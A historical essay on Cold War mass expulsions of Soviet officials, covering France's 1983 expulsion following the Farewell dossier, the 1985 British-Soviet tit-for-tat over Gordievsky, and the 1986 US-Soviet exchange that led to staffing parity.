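France publicly expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who left office in 1981, had usually dealt with Soviet spies by quietly removing a few of the worst offenders, according to Time's *France humiliates Moscow by expelling 47 Soviet officials*. The change came under his Socialist successor, François Mitterrand, whose officials had by then received an unusually detailed account of what the Soviet Union was stealing.

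In 1970 the KGB set up a section called Directorate T to study Western research and development. Its officers abroad were known as Line X. According to Oleson (2024), a KGB officer named Vladimir Vetrov got into trouble during a posting to Paris, and a Frenchman named Prévost, who worked with France's domestic counter-espionage service, the DST, helped him hide it from his superiors. Vetrov, an engineer by training, later worked in Moscow with access to Directorate T's papers. In March 1981 he began handing them to a Frenchman acting for the DST, according to *Farewell* (2021) by AASSDN, a French association of former intelligence personnel. The French gave Vetrov the code name Farewell.

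Gus Weiss, who had worked on the material for the White House, puts the delivery at 4,000 documents in *Duping the Soviets* (1996), while Riehle puts it at over 4,000 pages. The papers described Soviet officers and operations around the world. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2004), the Soviet Union was stealing radar, machine tools and semiconductors or buying them secretly through third parties, and used them to keep its military industry nearly competitive with America's.

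Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source at a conference in Ottawa in July 1981. The Americans then used the papers to run a deception, and AASSDN credits Weiss and the CIA with feeding false information to the Soviet services. This was an alternative to expulsion and to some extent conflicted with it, because an officer who has been sent home can no longer collect false information.

### The order of 5 April 1983

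Vetrov's deliveries ended in 1982, when the Soviet authorities arrested him on charges unrelated to spying for France. Around the end of that year, Mitterrand received a report on Soviet espionage from his interior ministry. Expelling Soviet officials while Vetrov was still supplying documents might have exposed him, so the timing is consistent with a decision to wait but does not prove one.

The DST may not have needed Vetrov for all the names. The Christian Science Monitor's *French patience snapped by Soviet snooping on high-tech industries and military bases* reported that French counter-espionage had known the extent of Soviet spying, and which diplomats took part, for at least three years. A former head of the service blamed the earlier inaction on the foreign ministry, which he accused of knowingly tolerating Soviet spying. If the newspaper was right, Vetrov, like Oleg Lyalin in London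 in 1971, gave politicians a better reason to act on suspicions that the security service already held. The Los Angeles Times gave a different immediate cause, placing the expulsion after the murder of a French counter-espionage agent.

On 5 April France ordered out 45 Soviet diplomatic and military officials and two Soviet correspondents. The interior ministry said that they had carried out a "systematic search on French territory for technological and scientific information", particularly on military subjects. It added that the number of Soviet citizens living in France had risen by about 1,400 in ten years, to 2,406 at the start of 1982. About 700 of them were thought to hold official passports, and French counter-espionage officials told news agencies that they considered about a third of these to be professional intelligence officers.

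That would make roughly 230 officers, so France removed about a fifth of those it suspected. Britain had removed about half or more in 1971. France, unlike Britain, seems to have aimed at one kind of spying rather than at the whole Soviet intelligence presence.

The French government did not disclose what each of the 47 had done. Early official statements in several countries also implied that the information had come from Vladimir Kuzichkin, a KGB officer who had defected the year before. Riehle reads this as an attempt to draw attention away from Vetrov. Vetrov was already in prison, so the attempt could at most have delayed the discovery that he was also a French agent. The Soviets executed him in 1985.

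According to one story, a French official privately showed a Soviet diplomat a KGB document to prove the charge. Neither of the U.S. State Department's accounts of the expulsion mentions this. If it happened, it would have discouraged Moscow from contesting the facts, but also revealed to the KGB that someone had copied its papers.

### Why Moscow expelled nobody

The Soviet news agency TASS called the order "absolutely arbitrary" on 6 April and said Paris was entirely responsible for the consequences. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets blast French expulsion of officials* reported that foreign diplomats in Moscow assumed the Soviet Union would soon expel some French officials. The Soviet Union did not retaliate, as the 1984 draft confirms, and the Los Angeles Times (1987) later called this surprising.

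Moscow could have responded with a token gesture, as it had before. When Norway expelled three members of the Soviet trade mission for industrial espionage in 1981, Moscow barred two Norwegian diplomats who had already finished their postings there, according to the State Department's *Expulsion of Soviet Representatives from Foreign Countries 1970-81*. It had done the same to former British staff in 1971.

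State Department officials thought that Moscow retaliated more readily against important countries, countries with large missions in the Soviet Union and countries with which it was on bad terms. They could compare four Western mass expulsions, by Britain and Belgium in 1971, Canada in 1978 and France in 1983, and Moscow had retaliated only against Britain. Their figures for the smaller cases are uncertain. They counted 32 officials expelled by Belgium, whereas Riehle and the department's own 1987 survey give nine.

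The size of the French mission can hardly explain why Moscow did not retaliate in 1983, because it did retaliate against France later. In early 1986 France expelled four Soviet diplomats, and Moscow ordered out four French officials within hours (Bernstein, 1986, *France Expels 4 Russians and Moscow Retaliates*). Another exchange followed in 1987, after France accused Soviet officials of spying on its Ariane rocket.

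French politics may partly explain Moscow's restraint. Communists held posts in Mitterrand's government in 1983. Before Moscow had shown how it would respond, diplomats there speculated that if Soviet leaders chose caution, they would also advise the French Communist Party against an extreme response such as leaving the coalition. A visit to Moscow by the French foreign minister earlier that year had also begun to repair relations, which had cooled since Mitterrand's election. By 1986, when Moscow matched France's expulsion of four people, the Communists had left the government. The number mattered too, since matching four expulsions did little damage, while matching 47 would have caused a major break. But this does not explain why Moscow did not choose a small reply, as it had with Britain.

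The American finding about hard evidence and silence is of limited help in explaining the French case. France may have had the best evidence of any of these governments, but its expulsion was one of the most public of the Cold War. Publicity did not make retaliation inevitable.

### Removing the people who stole the technology

France shared its information with allies. Riehle writes that over the following weeks nine countries, including the United States, West Germany and Japan, expelled nearly 150 more officers accused of collecting science and technology. This figure is hard to reconcile with the State Department's total for 1983, which leaves 52 expulsions for all other countries and reasons after subtracting France's 47 and the 18 each by Iran and Bangladesh. Either the allies removed about a hundred people quietly or Riehle's figure is too high.

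In public, some allies acted on a small scale. Japan expelled a Soviet diplomat in June 1983 for trying to get secrets from a computer company, and barred an engineer who had already left. Another diplomat, who reportedly led a KGB team of 20 collecting computer, ceramics and optical fibre technology, took the same flight home. On those figures, most of the team may have stayed in Japan.

The expulsions still did serious damage. Riehle quotes one assessment that Line X operations in Europe collapsed, and Weiss thought the Soviet programme for acquiring high-performance computers collapsed just when the military needed it. Weiss was not a neutral judge, since he had helped run the American side of the affair, but the effect on Line X is plausible because the expulsions removed officers in several countries at about the same time.

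France could identify these people because the theft depended on officers who lived in the country and had to meet their sources. The expulsions recovered no technology and left Soviet demand for Western technology unchanged, and the government did not try to match their number to the value of what the Soviet Union had taken. In 1991 two KGB officers defected in Italy and Belgium and revealed that the service had replaced the expelled officers and rebuilt its collection effort. Some of the officers Belgium expelled the next year had been handling an agent the KGB had recruited as early as 1967.

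## Britain and the Soviet Union trade expulsions, 1985

Britain and the Soviet Union expelled each other's officials twice in 1985. In April Britain expelled five Soviets and the Soviet Union expelled three Britons. In September each country expelled 31 people, with Moscow matching the British number at every step. It had not matched the expulsions by Britain in 1971 or by France in 1983.

### The April exchange

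On Thursday 18 April the Foreign Office told the Soviet ambassador that it wanted five officials out of the country. It planned to announce only two of the removals, those of Captain Los, an assistant naval attaché, and a Mr Grigorov, who worked for Aeroflot. These two had seven days to leave. The other three had a month, and Britain would keep their names out of the press as long as Moscow did not retaliate. If the Soviet Union expelled any member of the British community in Moscow, Britain would publicly expel the three and reduce the number of staff allowed at the Soviet embassy. The foreign secretary, Sir Geoffrey Howe, described these terms to the House of Commons the following Tuesday, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

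The terms gave Moscow some reason for restraint, since it would avoid publicity for three officers and could presumably replace them. Moscow rejected the terms and on 22 April ordered out three members of the British embassy staff, including the naval attaché, as the Los Angeles Times' *British, Soviet Aides Ousted* reported. That night Britain named the three remaining Soviets, gave them seven days to leave and cut the ceiling.

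Denis Healey, Labour's foreign affairs spokesman, asked why Howe had not tried to remove all five quietly, and suggested that a leak to a British newspaper had forced him to go public. Howe answered that a lower ceiling would have started speculation anyway, and that the government had to show it would not tolerate spying. There had been a leak, for which the Foreign Office expressed regret to the Soviet ambassador, and Howe's office warned Downing Street that it might worsen the Soviet response, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Expulsion of Soviet Officials*. This does not prove that Howe had meant to keep all five removals secret, but the episode is a poor test of quiet expulsion because Moscow faced public accusations from the start.

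### Gordievsky's escape and the offer over his family

Oleg Gordievsky joined the KGB in 1962 and worked secretly for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, for more than a decade. He came to London in 1982, and the Foreign Office later identified him as the KGB's chief there. In the summer of 1985 the KGB began to suspect him and called him back to Moscow. He went out jogging one morning and did not return. British officers smuggled him out of the country in the boot of a car.

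Sir Bryan Cartledge arrived in Moscow as British ambassador that August. In a 2007 oral history published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, he recalled that for about three weeks the Soviet authorities assumed Gordievsky was still somewhere in the Soviet Union.

Gordievsky's wife and daughters had stayed behind. The Associated Press' *UK files reveal fears over Soviet spy fallout*, based on declassified government files, reports that the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, approved offering Moscow a deal in which Britain would not expel all the KGB officers he had exposed if the family could join him. Moscow refused. In *HETMAN*, a minute to Thatcher headed with Gordievsky's British codename, Howe called it inconceivable that the Russians would release the family.

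The offer could work only while the officers were still in London, so Britain had to delay expelling them to make it. The offer also revealed to Moscow that Gordievsky had reached the West and that expulsions were likely. This may help explain why the Soviet reply to the expulsions took only two days.

### Howe's nine and Thatcher's 25

Howe wanted to expel nine people. Mikhail Gorbachev had become Soviet leader in March, and Thatcher had called him a man "we can do business with" after his visit to Britain in December 1984. Howe feared that a mass expulsion would wreck the chance of better relations. He predicted in a memo that Moscow would "freeze the Anglo/Soviet dialogue", probably for two or three years.

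Howe did not object to large expulsions in principle. In *Proposed Expulsion of Soviet Intelligence Officers*, a minute apparently written that April, he had told Thatcher that Britain needed to combine large-scale expulsion with continued dialogue. By September he seems to have been asking how many expulsions Britain could make without ending that dialogue.

In *HETMAN*, Thatcher's private secretary, Charles Powell, told Howe's office that she wanted a press statement that did not "mince words" about the Russians being caught red-handed. She reluctantly agreed to wait until 12 September but wanted plans ready in case Britain had to act sooner.

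The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *No.10 record of conversation* describes a meeting between Thatcher, Howe, Sir Robert Armstrong, who was the cabinet secretary, and the heads of MI6 and MI5. They decided to give up on the family's release and expel 25 Soviets. A Foreign Office minister, Malcolm Rifkind, later told Parliament that these were the officers against whom Britain had "incontrovertible evidence of the most unacceptable activities". Britain therefore based the number on a list of names, as it had in 1971.

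Britain announced the expulsion of 25 Soviets on Thursday 12 September. Only six of them were diplomats, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain expels 25 Soviets on espionage charges*. Most of the others worked as journalists, as trade officials or in other non-diplomatic jobs.

On the same day, Britain raised its limit on Soviet diplomats from 39 to 46, apparently to soften the blow, the Los Angeles Times' *British Consider Expelling More Soviet Envoys* reported. The increase restored nearly all the posts lost since 1980, when the Soviet embassy had 47 diplomats, according to Hansard. The expulsions left 33 Soviet diplomats in London, so Moscow could send 13 more. Howe's wish for dialogue had some effect even though he lost the argument over the number of expulsions.

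### Moscow's matched reply

On Saturday 14 September the Soviet Union gave 25 Britons 48 hours to leave. Vladimir Suslov, who headed the foreign ministry department responsible for Britain, summoned Cartledge to tell him. A few weeks earlier Cartledge had posed with his whole staff for the photograph that marks a new ambassador's arrival. Suslov now took out a copy and put his fingers on the heads of the two people who had got Gordievsky out.

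The Soviet list, like the British one, covered a mixture of jobs. Stars and Stripes (1985), the American military newspaper, reported that the Soviet list included three first secretaries, two second secretaries, other embassy staff, five journalists and two businessmen. The journalists worked for Reuters, the BBC and several newspapers.

Cartledge remembered 23 names on the Soviet list, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *24 Soviet diplomats expelled from UK* gives 24 for the British order, but contemporary reports and the declassified record both give 25.

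Reporters described the speed and intensity of the Soviet reply as unprecedented. Some analysts thought the new leadership wanted to show it was tough. Moscow could also match 25 expulsions more easily than the 105 of 1971, because the two countries' embassies were now of similar size. Armstrong told Thatcher in another minute that the response was harsh but carefully planned to match the British action. If he was right, Moscow was already limiting the quarrel, because it could have expelled more people than Britain had.

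### Cartledge argues against a second British expulsion

Cartledge telegraphed London the same day. In *Retaliatory Expulsion from Moscow*, as the Margaret Thatcher Foundation summarises it, he wrote that the "savage scale" of the Soviet reply exceeded his worst expectations. He thought it suggested the Russians had worked out how Gordievsky reached the West. He urged ministers to "dispense with the indulgence of counter-retaliation".

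He later explained that the embassy could not spare any more people and that he could not see where a series of retaliations would end. He also passed on a maxim that a senior colleague had taught him in the 1960s for dealing with the KGB: "Never engage in a pissing match with a skunk: He possesses important natural advantages." Someone in Downing Street leaked the line to *The Guardian*, which infuriated him.

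Cartledge had the stronger argument about the likely consequences. The Soviet Union had just shown that it would match Britain's expulsions, so if Britain expelled six more people, the embassy would probably lose about six more. He would also have to run the embassy with the staff who remained.

Ministers disagreed about whether Britain could leave the Soviet reply unanswered. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Retaliatory Expulsions from Moscow*, the Foreign Office told Cartledge that there had to be further expulsions but that a third round should be avoided. Armstrong, in *HETMAN*, suggested more expulsions or tighter limits on where Soviet officials could travel, presented in a way that signalled "an end to the matter". Howe argued in public that Britain had acted on plain evidence and that the Soviet reply was "unjustified". On this view, failing to respond would have treated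 25 spies and 25 innocent Britons as equivalent.

The Foreign Office had also warned Moscow that Britain would respond if Moscow retaliated. Ministers had carried out the same kind of warning in April, and backing down would have weakened such warnings. But the warning had failed to deter Moscow both times, which gave some support to Cartledge's doubts. He telegraphed again to say that he regretted the ministers' decision.

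### Six more on each side

Thatcher met Howe and the home secretary, Douglas Hurd, at midday on Monday 16 September, three hours before leaving for Egypt. That day Britain ordered six more Soviets to leave by 7 October. It also cut the overall ceiling on Soviet officials in Britain from 211 to 205, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Order Expulsion of 6 More Soviets*. The newspaper took the decision as a sign that Thatcher had persuaded Howe to keep to a tough line.

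In October a Labour MP, Eric Deakins, asked why, if these six were spies, Britain had let them stay when it expelled the 25. According to Hansard, Rifkind replied that there were "degrees of involvement in intelligence activities". Britain had first expelled the officers whose conduct was worst. It had then expelled the six, whom it had also identified as working for Soviet intelligence, "though of lesser importance", because Moscow had retaliated.

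The answer was coherent, but it was also an admission that the six would probably have stayed in London if Moscow had not replied. Britain had been willing to tolerate them, and expelled them more to make a diplomatic point than to remove an urgent threat. Howe had obscured this at the time by saying that the six were "involved similarly in unacceptable activities". Rifkind's ranking also meant that each further list would contain less important officers, while the Britons expelled in return might be as valuable as before.

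On 18 September the Soviet Union expelled five members of the British embassy staff and a journalist. *Envoys told to leave* (The Press, 1985) lists a first secretary, an assistant air attaché, two people from the attaché's office, a communications official and a Reuters correspondent. Their posts closely matched those of the people Britain had expelled, who were a first secretary, an assistant air attaché, two clerks, a correspondent for a Soviet press agency and the director of a shipping company. Cartledge called the Soviet expulsions "a vengeful and spiteful act" against blameless people. But Moscow's care in copying the British list suggests that it did not want to go further.

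### Why Britain stopped at 31

Thatcher heard the news during her Middle East trip and announced the same day that Britain would not respond again. "We wish to draw a line under it", she told reporters at Luxor (*Remarks on Soviet expulsion of British diplomats*, Margaret Thatcher Foundation). She denied backing down. *U.K. stops at 31-31* (The Press, 1985) reported her explanation that Gordievsky had named all 31 of the expelled Soviets and that Britain had broken the back of Soviet intelligence activity in the country, so it had no need to do more.

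It fits what ministers had decided before Moscow's second reply, though it sounds like a way of saving face. They had planned one more round of expulsions and then a stop. The Guardian's *When UK and Russia last brawled over spies in 1985* later credited Cartledge's telegram with ending the exchange. He may have strengthened the case against a third round, but ministers had rejected his advice against a second.

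Thatcher was more determined than Howe to end the affair. Around 19 September Powell told Howe's office that she strongly disagreed with one of his proposals and did not want to continue "guerilla warfare either overtly or through deliberate leaks". The wording suggests that Howe, who had wanted fewer expulsions than she did, had proposed a less open way of keeping up the pressure. Cartledge soon reported that Moscow also wanted to end the dispute, and he had doubts about publishing more details of Gordievsky's escape.

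Gordievsky had also identified Czech, Bulgarian and East German intelligence officers in Britain. The Foreign Office recommended leaving them alone. Thatcher agreed, but Powell added in *Gordievsky and the East European Connection* that she "hopes that they are being very closely watched".

### How equal numbers did unequal harm

In May 1985 the two embassies were close in size, with 71 staff from home at Britain's in Moscow and 83 at the Soviet Union's in London, according to figures Rifkind gave in Hansard. But the Soviet Union had many more people in Britain outside its embassy, including 45 at its trade delegation, a separate body with no British counterpart in Moscow. It could therefore lose 25 people while giving up only six diplomats, whereas most of the Britons Moscow could expel worked at the embassy.

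de Borchgrave (1985), in *BRITISH BLUSH RED, LIKE SPIES, AS A DEFECTOR TELLS 100 NAMES*, counted 23 people lost from the British embassy over the two rounds. The lists support this figure, since 31 people less six journalists and two businessmen leaves 23. It may also be the source of the 23 that Cartledge remembered for the first list alone.

| September 1985 | Britons in the Soviet Union | Soviets in Britain |
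|---|---|---|
| Embassy staff in May | 71 | 83 |
| Embassy staff expelled | 23 | At least 10 |
| Share of embassy staff | About 32% | At least 12% |
| Total presence | About 100 people working there | Ceiling of 211 before the second cut |
| Total expelled | 31 | 31 |
| Share of total presence | About 31% | 13% to 15% |

The shares are approximate. The Soviet embassy figure counts only the six diplomats on the first list and the four embassy employees on the second, but the first 25 may have included other embassy employees. The last row depends on whether the ceiling of 211 already accounted for those 25. Even so, Britain lost at least twice as large a share of its people as the Soviet Union did.

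Cartledge remembered even larger losses, a third of his staff in the first round and half after the second. Going by the figures for May, the losses appear to have been a quarter and a third, though he may have been thinking of the people he relied on most.

The exchange also hurt Britain more because of whom each side expelled. Cartledge said that he lost all his Russian speakers "at a stroke", and that the Soviet authorities always chose them to cause the most damage. Without Russian speakers, an embassy can do little reporting on Soviet politics and has trouble with everyday business, and new staff need years to learn the language. The Soviet officers expelled from London were of limited further use there because Gordievsky had already exposed them.

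Craig Murray, a former British diplomat who joined the Foreign Office that year, claims in *Those Diplomatic Expulsions* (2017) that Moscow deliberately expelled 25 people who were not spies, to show that it knew who the real ones were. This is probably wrong, since other accounts put the two officers who had rescued Gordievsky on the list. A reader who said he had dealt with Soviet affairs at the Foreign Office also disputed the claim, and put the number of MI6 staff in Moscow at six or seven. If that is right, most of the embassy staff expelled must have been ordinary diplomats and support staff, and Murray's practical point that the Foreign Office had few spare Russian speakers to replace them still holds.

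### How long the freeze lasted

Howe met Eduard Shevardnadze, who had replaced Gromyko as Soviet foreign minister in July, in New York on 23 September 1985, five days after the last expulsions. Howe had some reason to expect a longer freeze, because relations had taken about two years to recover after the 1971 expulsions. He told the Commons on 8 November that he had made clear Britain wanted a constructive long-term relationship, though not at the expense of national security (Howe 1985, *1985 Speech on Foreign Affairs And Overseas Development*).

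For about three months, the embassy's diplomats could not get appointments with Soviet officials, and Cartledge said they could not do their job. This ended when Shevardnadze agreed to see him. Cartledge attributed the quick recovery in relations to Gorbachev's more pragmatic foreign policy, but said the loss of staff was more serious than he had feared and took a long time to make good.

Thatcher visited Moscow in the spring of 1987, about eighteen months after the expulsions, and Cartledge thought the visit marked a significant return to normal relations. Howe's forecast was therefore much too gloomy, since he was predicting the effects of a single mass expulsion and relations recovered within months even after two mass expulsions.

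Howe was wrong about relations between the governments, but that does not show that expelling 25 was better than expelling the nine he preferred. Moscow matched both British lists, so it might well have matched a list of nine, and the embassy would then have kept many of the people it lost. But up to 16 officers whom Thatcher wanted out would have stayed in London.

Britain and the Soviet Union next traded expulsions on this scale in May 1989, when Britain quietly ordered 11 people to leave and Moscow retaliated, as the Los Angeles Times' *London and Moscow Swap Expulsions* reported. Gordievsky's wife and daughters spent six years under KGB surveillance before Moscow let them join him in 1991.

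## The United States and the Soviet Union trade expulsions, 1986

A year after Britain and the Soviet Union stopped at 31 expulsions each, the United States and the Soviet Union had a longer exchange. By the end of October 1986, Washington had expelled 80 Soviet officials and Moscow had expelled ten Americans. Moscow had also withdrawn about 260 Soviet citizens who worked for the American embassy in Moscow and consulate in Leningrad. Losing these local staff disrupted the American missions more than the ten expulsions did.

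| Date in 1986 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 March | Washington orders the Soviet missions to the United Nations to shrink from 275 people to 170 by April 1988. |
| 23 August | The FBI arrests Gennady Zakharov in New York. |
| 30 August | The KGB arrests Nicholas Daniloff in Moscow. |
| 17 September | Washington orders out 25 named officials of the United Nations missions. |
| 29–30 September | Daniloff and Zakharov go home. |
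| 11–12 October | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Reykjavik. |
| 19 October | Moscow expels five Americans. |
| 21 October | Washington expels 55 Soviets and sets equal ceilings. |
| 22 October | Moscow expels five more Americans and withdraws the local staff. |
| 23 October | Washington declares a truce. |
| 31 October | The 55 Soviets fly home. |

### The order to the United Nations missions

The Soviet Union had three missions to the United Nations in New York, because the Soviet republics of Ukraine and Byelorussia had their own seats. American officials said that the three together were more than twice as large as any other country's mission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Being Expelled Are All Spies, U.S. Says*.

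The March order set four deadlines, the first requiring a cut from 275 people to 250 by 1 October. The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president, justified the order by saying that Moscow had exploited the size of the missions for espionage. Their talking points are among the declassified papers in the Reagan Library's *Daniloff (2)*. The order let Moscow choose who went home, so Moscow could have given up clerks and kept its intelligence officers.

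FBI director William Webster suggested to Senator Patrick Leahy that the cuts required by the order were meaningless because a planned Soviet consulate in New York would push the numbers up again. The State Department complained to the FBI about the remark and assured the NSC that the consulate would not undo the cuts, according to a memo in the Reagan Library's *Important History Pre-1987*.

The order's legality was also in doubt, because these missions were accredited to the United Nations. Alexander Belonogov, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, called the requirement "absolutely illegal" on 12 September and said his government was making no reductions. According to the NSC's chronology, the secretary of state, George Shultz, had reservations about the wisdom and legality of the president's directive.

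### Zakharov, Daniloff and the 25

Zakharov was a KGB officer who worked on scientific affairs in the United Nations secretariat. According to an FBI spokesman cited by the U.S. State Department, he had paid an informant thousands of dollars for information on robotics, computers and artificial intelligence. The informant was working for the FBI, which arrested Zakharov on a New York subway platform just after he had received three classified documents. As a secretariat employee, he had no diplomatic immunity, so the United States could prosecute him.

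A week later the KGB arrested Daniloff, the Moscow correspondent of *U.S. News & World Report*, after a Soviet acquaintance handed him a package that allegedly contained secret papers. Reagan wrote to Gorbachev that Daniloff was innocent and that the United States would regard his continued detention as hostage-taking. On 12 September the two governments moved each prisoner into the custody of his own country's embassy.

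The same day, Stephen Sestanovich of the NSC staff wrote a memo on how hard to retaliate, answering colleagues who wanted to hold back to avoid endangering a summit. He thought Moscow would read restraint as eagerness for a summit and demand more on other issues. He also argued that a firm response would give Reagan more freedom at home to make concessions on arms control. He recommended settling the Daniloff case quickly, which would free the administration to retaliate, and mentioned a "much larger list of expellees".

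On 17 September the United States gave Moscow a list of 25 people who had to leave New York by 1 October. According to the NSC papers, the list concentrated on the officials most active in intelligence. By ignoring the March order, Moscow had lost the right to choose who left.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders 25 in Soviet U.N. Mission to Leave* reported that a White House spokesman, Larry Speakes, called the order "unrelated in our minds" to Daniloff. Another official told the newspaper that the order's brusque tone and sudden release reflected the strain over the case. The internal papers make Speakes's denial hard to accept in full. Washington had set the October deadline long before either arrest, but talking points for a press briefing on 2 October included the 25 in the KGB's losses from seizing Daniloff, which they put at "not 1 but 26 spies".

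The talks continued despite the expulsions. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, arrived in Washington two days after the order, and the exchange that freed Daniloff and Zakharov followed within a fortnight. Washington also let its deadline slip to 14 October. It agreed to reconsider two or three names if Moscow could show they were not spies, but planned to replace them with other spies. Eleven of the 25 were still in New York after the Reykjavik summit, according to a press clipping in CIA files, and an unnamed official said the order against them stood.

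### Five Americans, then 55 Soviets

In its October talking points, the NSC treated the episode as over and wrote that "we held the high cards." Washington had warned Moscow that its response to any retaliation would reflect the number of officials each country had in the other, rather than match expulsions one for one. The NSC put those numbers at roughly 900 Soviet officials in the United States and 200 American officials in the Soviet Union.

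Moscow retaliated anyway on Sunday 19 October, a week after the summit and within days of the departure of the last of the 25. It told five Americans at the embassy and the Leningrad consulate to leave by 1 November. Moscow had expelled far fewer people than Washington, but Washington objected that it had answered expulsions from the United Nations with expulsions from an embassy and a consulate. Church's *Time* article *Bang! Bang! You're Out!* explained that the administration regarded United Nations staffing as separate from embassy and consulate staffing. The administration had warned Moscow that if it linked the two, the United States would enforce equal numbers of accredited diplomats, which Congress had already written into law.

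Reagan met his advisers on Monday to decide how to respond. The attorney general, Edwin Meese, and the CIA director, William Casey, wanted to reach staffing parity at once by expelling Soviets, and the FBI had drawn up a list of suspected spies. Congress had allowed three years to reach parity, and the administration could also have done so by sending more Americans to Moscow. Shultz argued for a less dramatic step because he wanted to protect the embassy in Moscow and keep staffing disputes separate from arms control, but Meese's view prevailed.

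On Tuesday the State Department ordered out 55 Soviets, 42 from the embassy in Washington and 13 from the consulate in San Francisco. Its spokesman, Charles Redman, expressed "regrets" and said Moscow had forced the decision on the administration, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Reagan Administration Expels 55 Soviets* (1986). The department declared five of the 55 persona non grata in reply to Moscow's expulsion of five Americans, and removed the other 50 to bring the Soviet missions down to new staff ceilings.

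An American study of November 1986, most of which is still classified, notes that the Soviet Union could refill the five posts. The ceilings had abolished the other 50. The United States had therefore matched the Soviet expulsions exactly and, on the same day, imposed a permanent cut ten times as large.

Officials gave different reasons for expelling 50 of the 55 Soviet diplomats. In a later survey, the State Department accused only the other five of improper activities and said that the 50 left to equalise numbers. At the time, NSC officials told reporters that all 55 had links to Soviet intelligence, and the Los Angeles Times' *55 Soviet Diplomats Depart U.S. on Charter Flight in Ouster War* attributes the same charge to the State Department. The United States probably set the number to achieve parity and chose the individuals based on the FBI's suspicions.

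### How parity turned retaliation into a rule

In 1985 Britain had to decide each time whether to respond to Moscow and how many people to expel. A parity rule settles both questions by comparing the number of officials on each side. Once Congress had declared that the two presences should be equal, the administration could describe the removal of 50 officials as compliance with the law, without having to show that the number matched anything Moscow had done on 19 October. Congress had set the standard and a deadline but had not ordered that week's expulsions. Meese persuaded Reagan to apply the standard early.

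The rule also bound the United States. Reciprocity already allowed Moscow to copy American limits. Now that Washington had announced equality as its policy, it would also struggle to object to any restriction Moscow applied to both sides. Moscow's best choice was a restriction that was formally equal but hurt the Americans far more.

### What the Politburo looked for

Gorbachev chaired a meeting of the Politburo, the committee that governed the Soviet Union, on 22 October. In the minutes, published in translation as *Expulsion of Soviet diplomats from the USA and planned Soviet retaliation* (1986), Politburo members work out what the American embassy needed that the Soviet embassy could do without.

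Gorbachev began by dismissing the American threat of further expulsions. He said contacts between the two countries were so limited that the Soviet embassy would manage even with fewer people. He then listed steps against the Americans, and Shevardnadze supplied most of the figures. For example, the Soviet Union hardly sent anyone to Washington on temporary duty, while the United States sent up to 500 people a year to Moscow. Shevardnadze said a rule of reciprocity "would hit the Americans stronger than us".

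| What the American missions relied on | Figure in the minutes | What Moscow announced |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet local staff | 250 | Withdrawal of 260, with about a dozen household workers exempt |
| Americans on temporary duty | Up to 500 a year | Limits on their number |
| The ambassador's personal guests | 180 to 200 a year | New controls on diplomats' visitors |
| Finnish attendants | 14 | No replacement of Soviet workers by people from third countries |

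The measures in the last column come from the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Expel Five Envoys, Pull Out Embassy Workers*. Moscow also imposed on the American missions the ceilings that Washington had set for the Soviet ones, and any replacement workers the Americans brought from home had to fit within them. Foreign ministry spokesman Gennady Gerasimov pointed out that the Americans employed 260 Soviets, while the Soviet missions employed eight Americans.

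Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, told the Politburo that his service had found many listening devices in Soviet offices in the United States and could show them at a press conference. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, asked how many the Americans had found in their own offices. Chebrikov said one, a ratio of 1 to 150 in Moscow's favour, and Gorbachev said they should keep the idea of a press conference in mind.

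Chebrikov's comparison would have been hard to defend in public. In August 1985 the United States had barred Soviet workers from the site of its new Moscow embassy after listening devices turned up throughout the structure, according to *U.S. Diplomats In Moscow Have Endured Without Support Staff Before*, a history by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

Gorbachev had also agreed with Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, that the Soviet Union should stop buying American corn for the time being. Gromyko proposed doing so without announcing it. "Perhaps we should not say it in our statement," he suggested. He gave no reason, but an unannounced halt would have hurt American farmers without giving Washington a formal measure to answer. The minutes do not show whether Moscow stopped the purchases.

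The members also froze the plans for new consulates in Kyiv and New York. The freeze removed, for the time being, the extra Soviet posts that had worried Webster in March.

Moscow expelled five people, including the naval and military attachés, a milder response than its leaders had discussed. Shevardnadze had proposed removing eight diplomats suspected of illegal activities, and Gorbachev had wanted to deport all the American military personnel. Washington had also declared five Soviets persona non grata, so Gerasimov could call Moscow's response "resolute but moderate".

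This plan probably predated the Politburo meeting. Shevardnadze spoke of "the proposal" to withdraw the workers, as if his ministry had brought it to the meeting. Richard Combs, then second in command at the American embassy, later recalled in an RFE/RL interview, *We'll Make This Thing Run Ourselves And To Hell With The Russians* (2017), that Soviet officials had informally warned the Americans that their local staff made them vulnerable if they kept expelling Soviets.

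### The ceiling of 251

Shevardnadze told the Politburo that each side would end up with "251 at embassies and 25 at consulates", a total of 276. The State Department had announced 225 for each embassy and 26 for each consulate, a total of 251 per side.

The American figures are right. Gerasimov himself announced 225 and 26 on the day the Politburo met, and the classified November study gives 251 as the total number of American officials allowed in the Soviet Union. Shevardnadze's statement that the Soviet missions had never filled their previous American quota of 320 also supports these figures. If the 50 posts Washington removed were exactly enough to reach the new ceiling, a limit of 251 means that there had been 301 Soviet officials, while a limit of 276 would mean 326, which is over the old quota. Shevardnadze or the note-taker seems to have mistaken the total for the embassy's share.

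In the minutes, Shevardnadze put the American missions at 229 people in Moscow and 25 in Leningrad, 254 in all. That figure and the 250 reported by the Los Angeles Times were both almost exactly at the new ceiling, so the United States had hardly any room to replace 260 workers with Americans. RFE/RL's history, however, says that the American presence was well below the ceiling.

The two countries' totals also covered different staff. The Soviet Union sent its own cooks, drivers and cleaners to Washington with diplomatic accreditation, so they counted towards its total, while the United States hired local workers in Moscow, who did not count towards the American total. Including these workers, the American missions had about 504 people and the new rules left room for 251, a loss of about half. The Soviet missions went from about 301 to 251, a loss of about a sixth. The NSC's comparison of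 900 officials with 200 did not show this American weakness because it counted only officials.

### Why Washington stopped

On Thursday 23 October the State Department announced that it would not expel anyone else. It would otherwise have expelled five more Soviets next, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Dept. Calls a Truce in 'Tit-for-Tat' Envoy Ousters*. Redman said that both governments had evidently accepted parity and should return to arms control.

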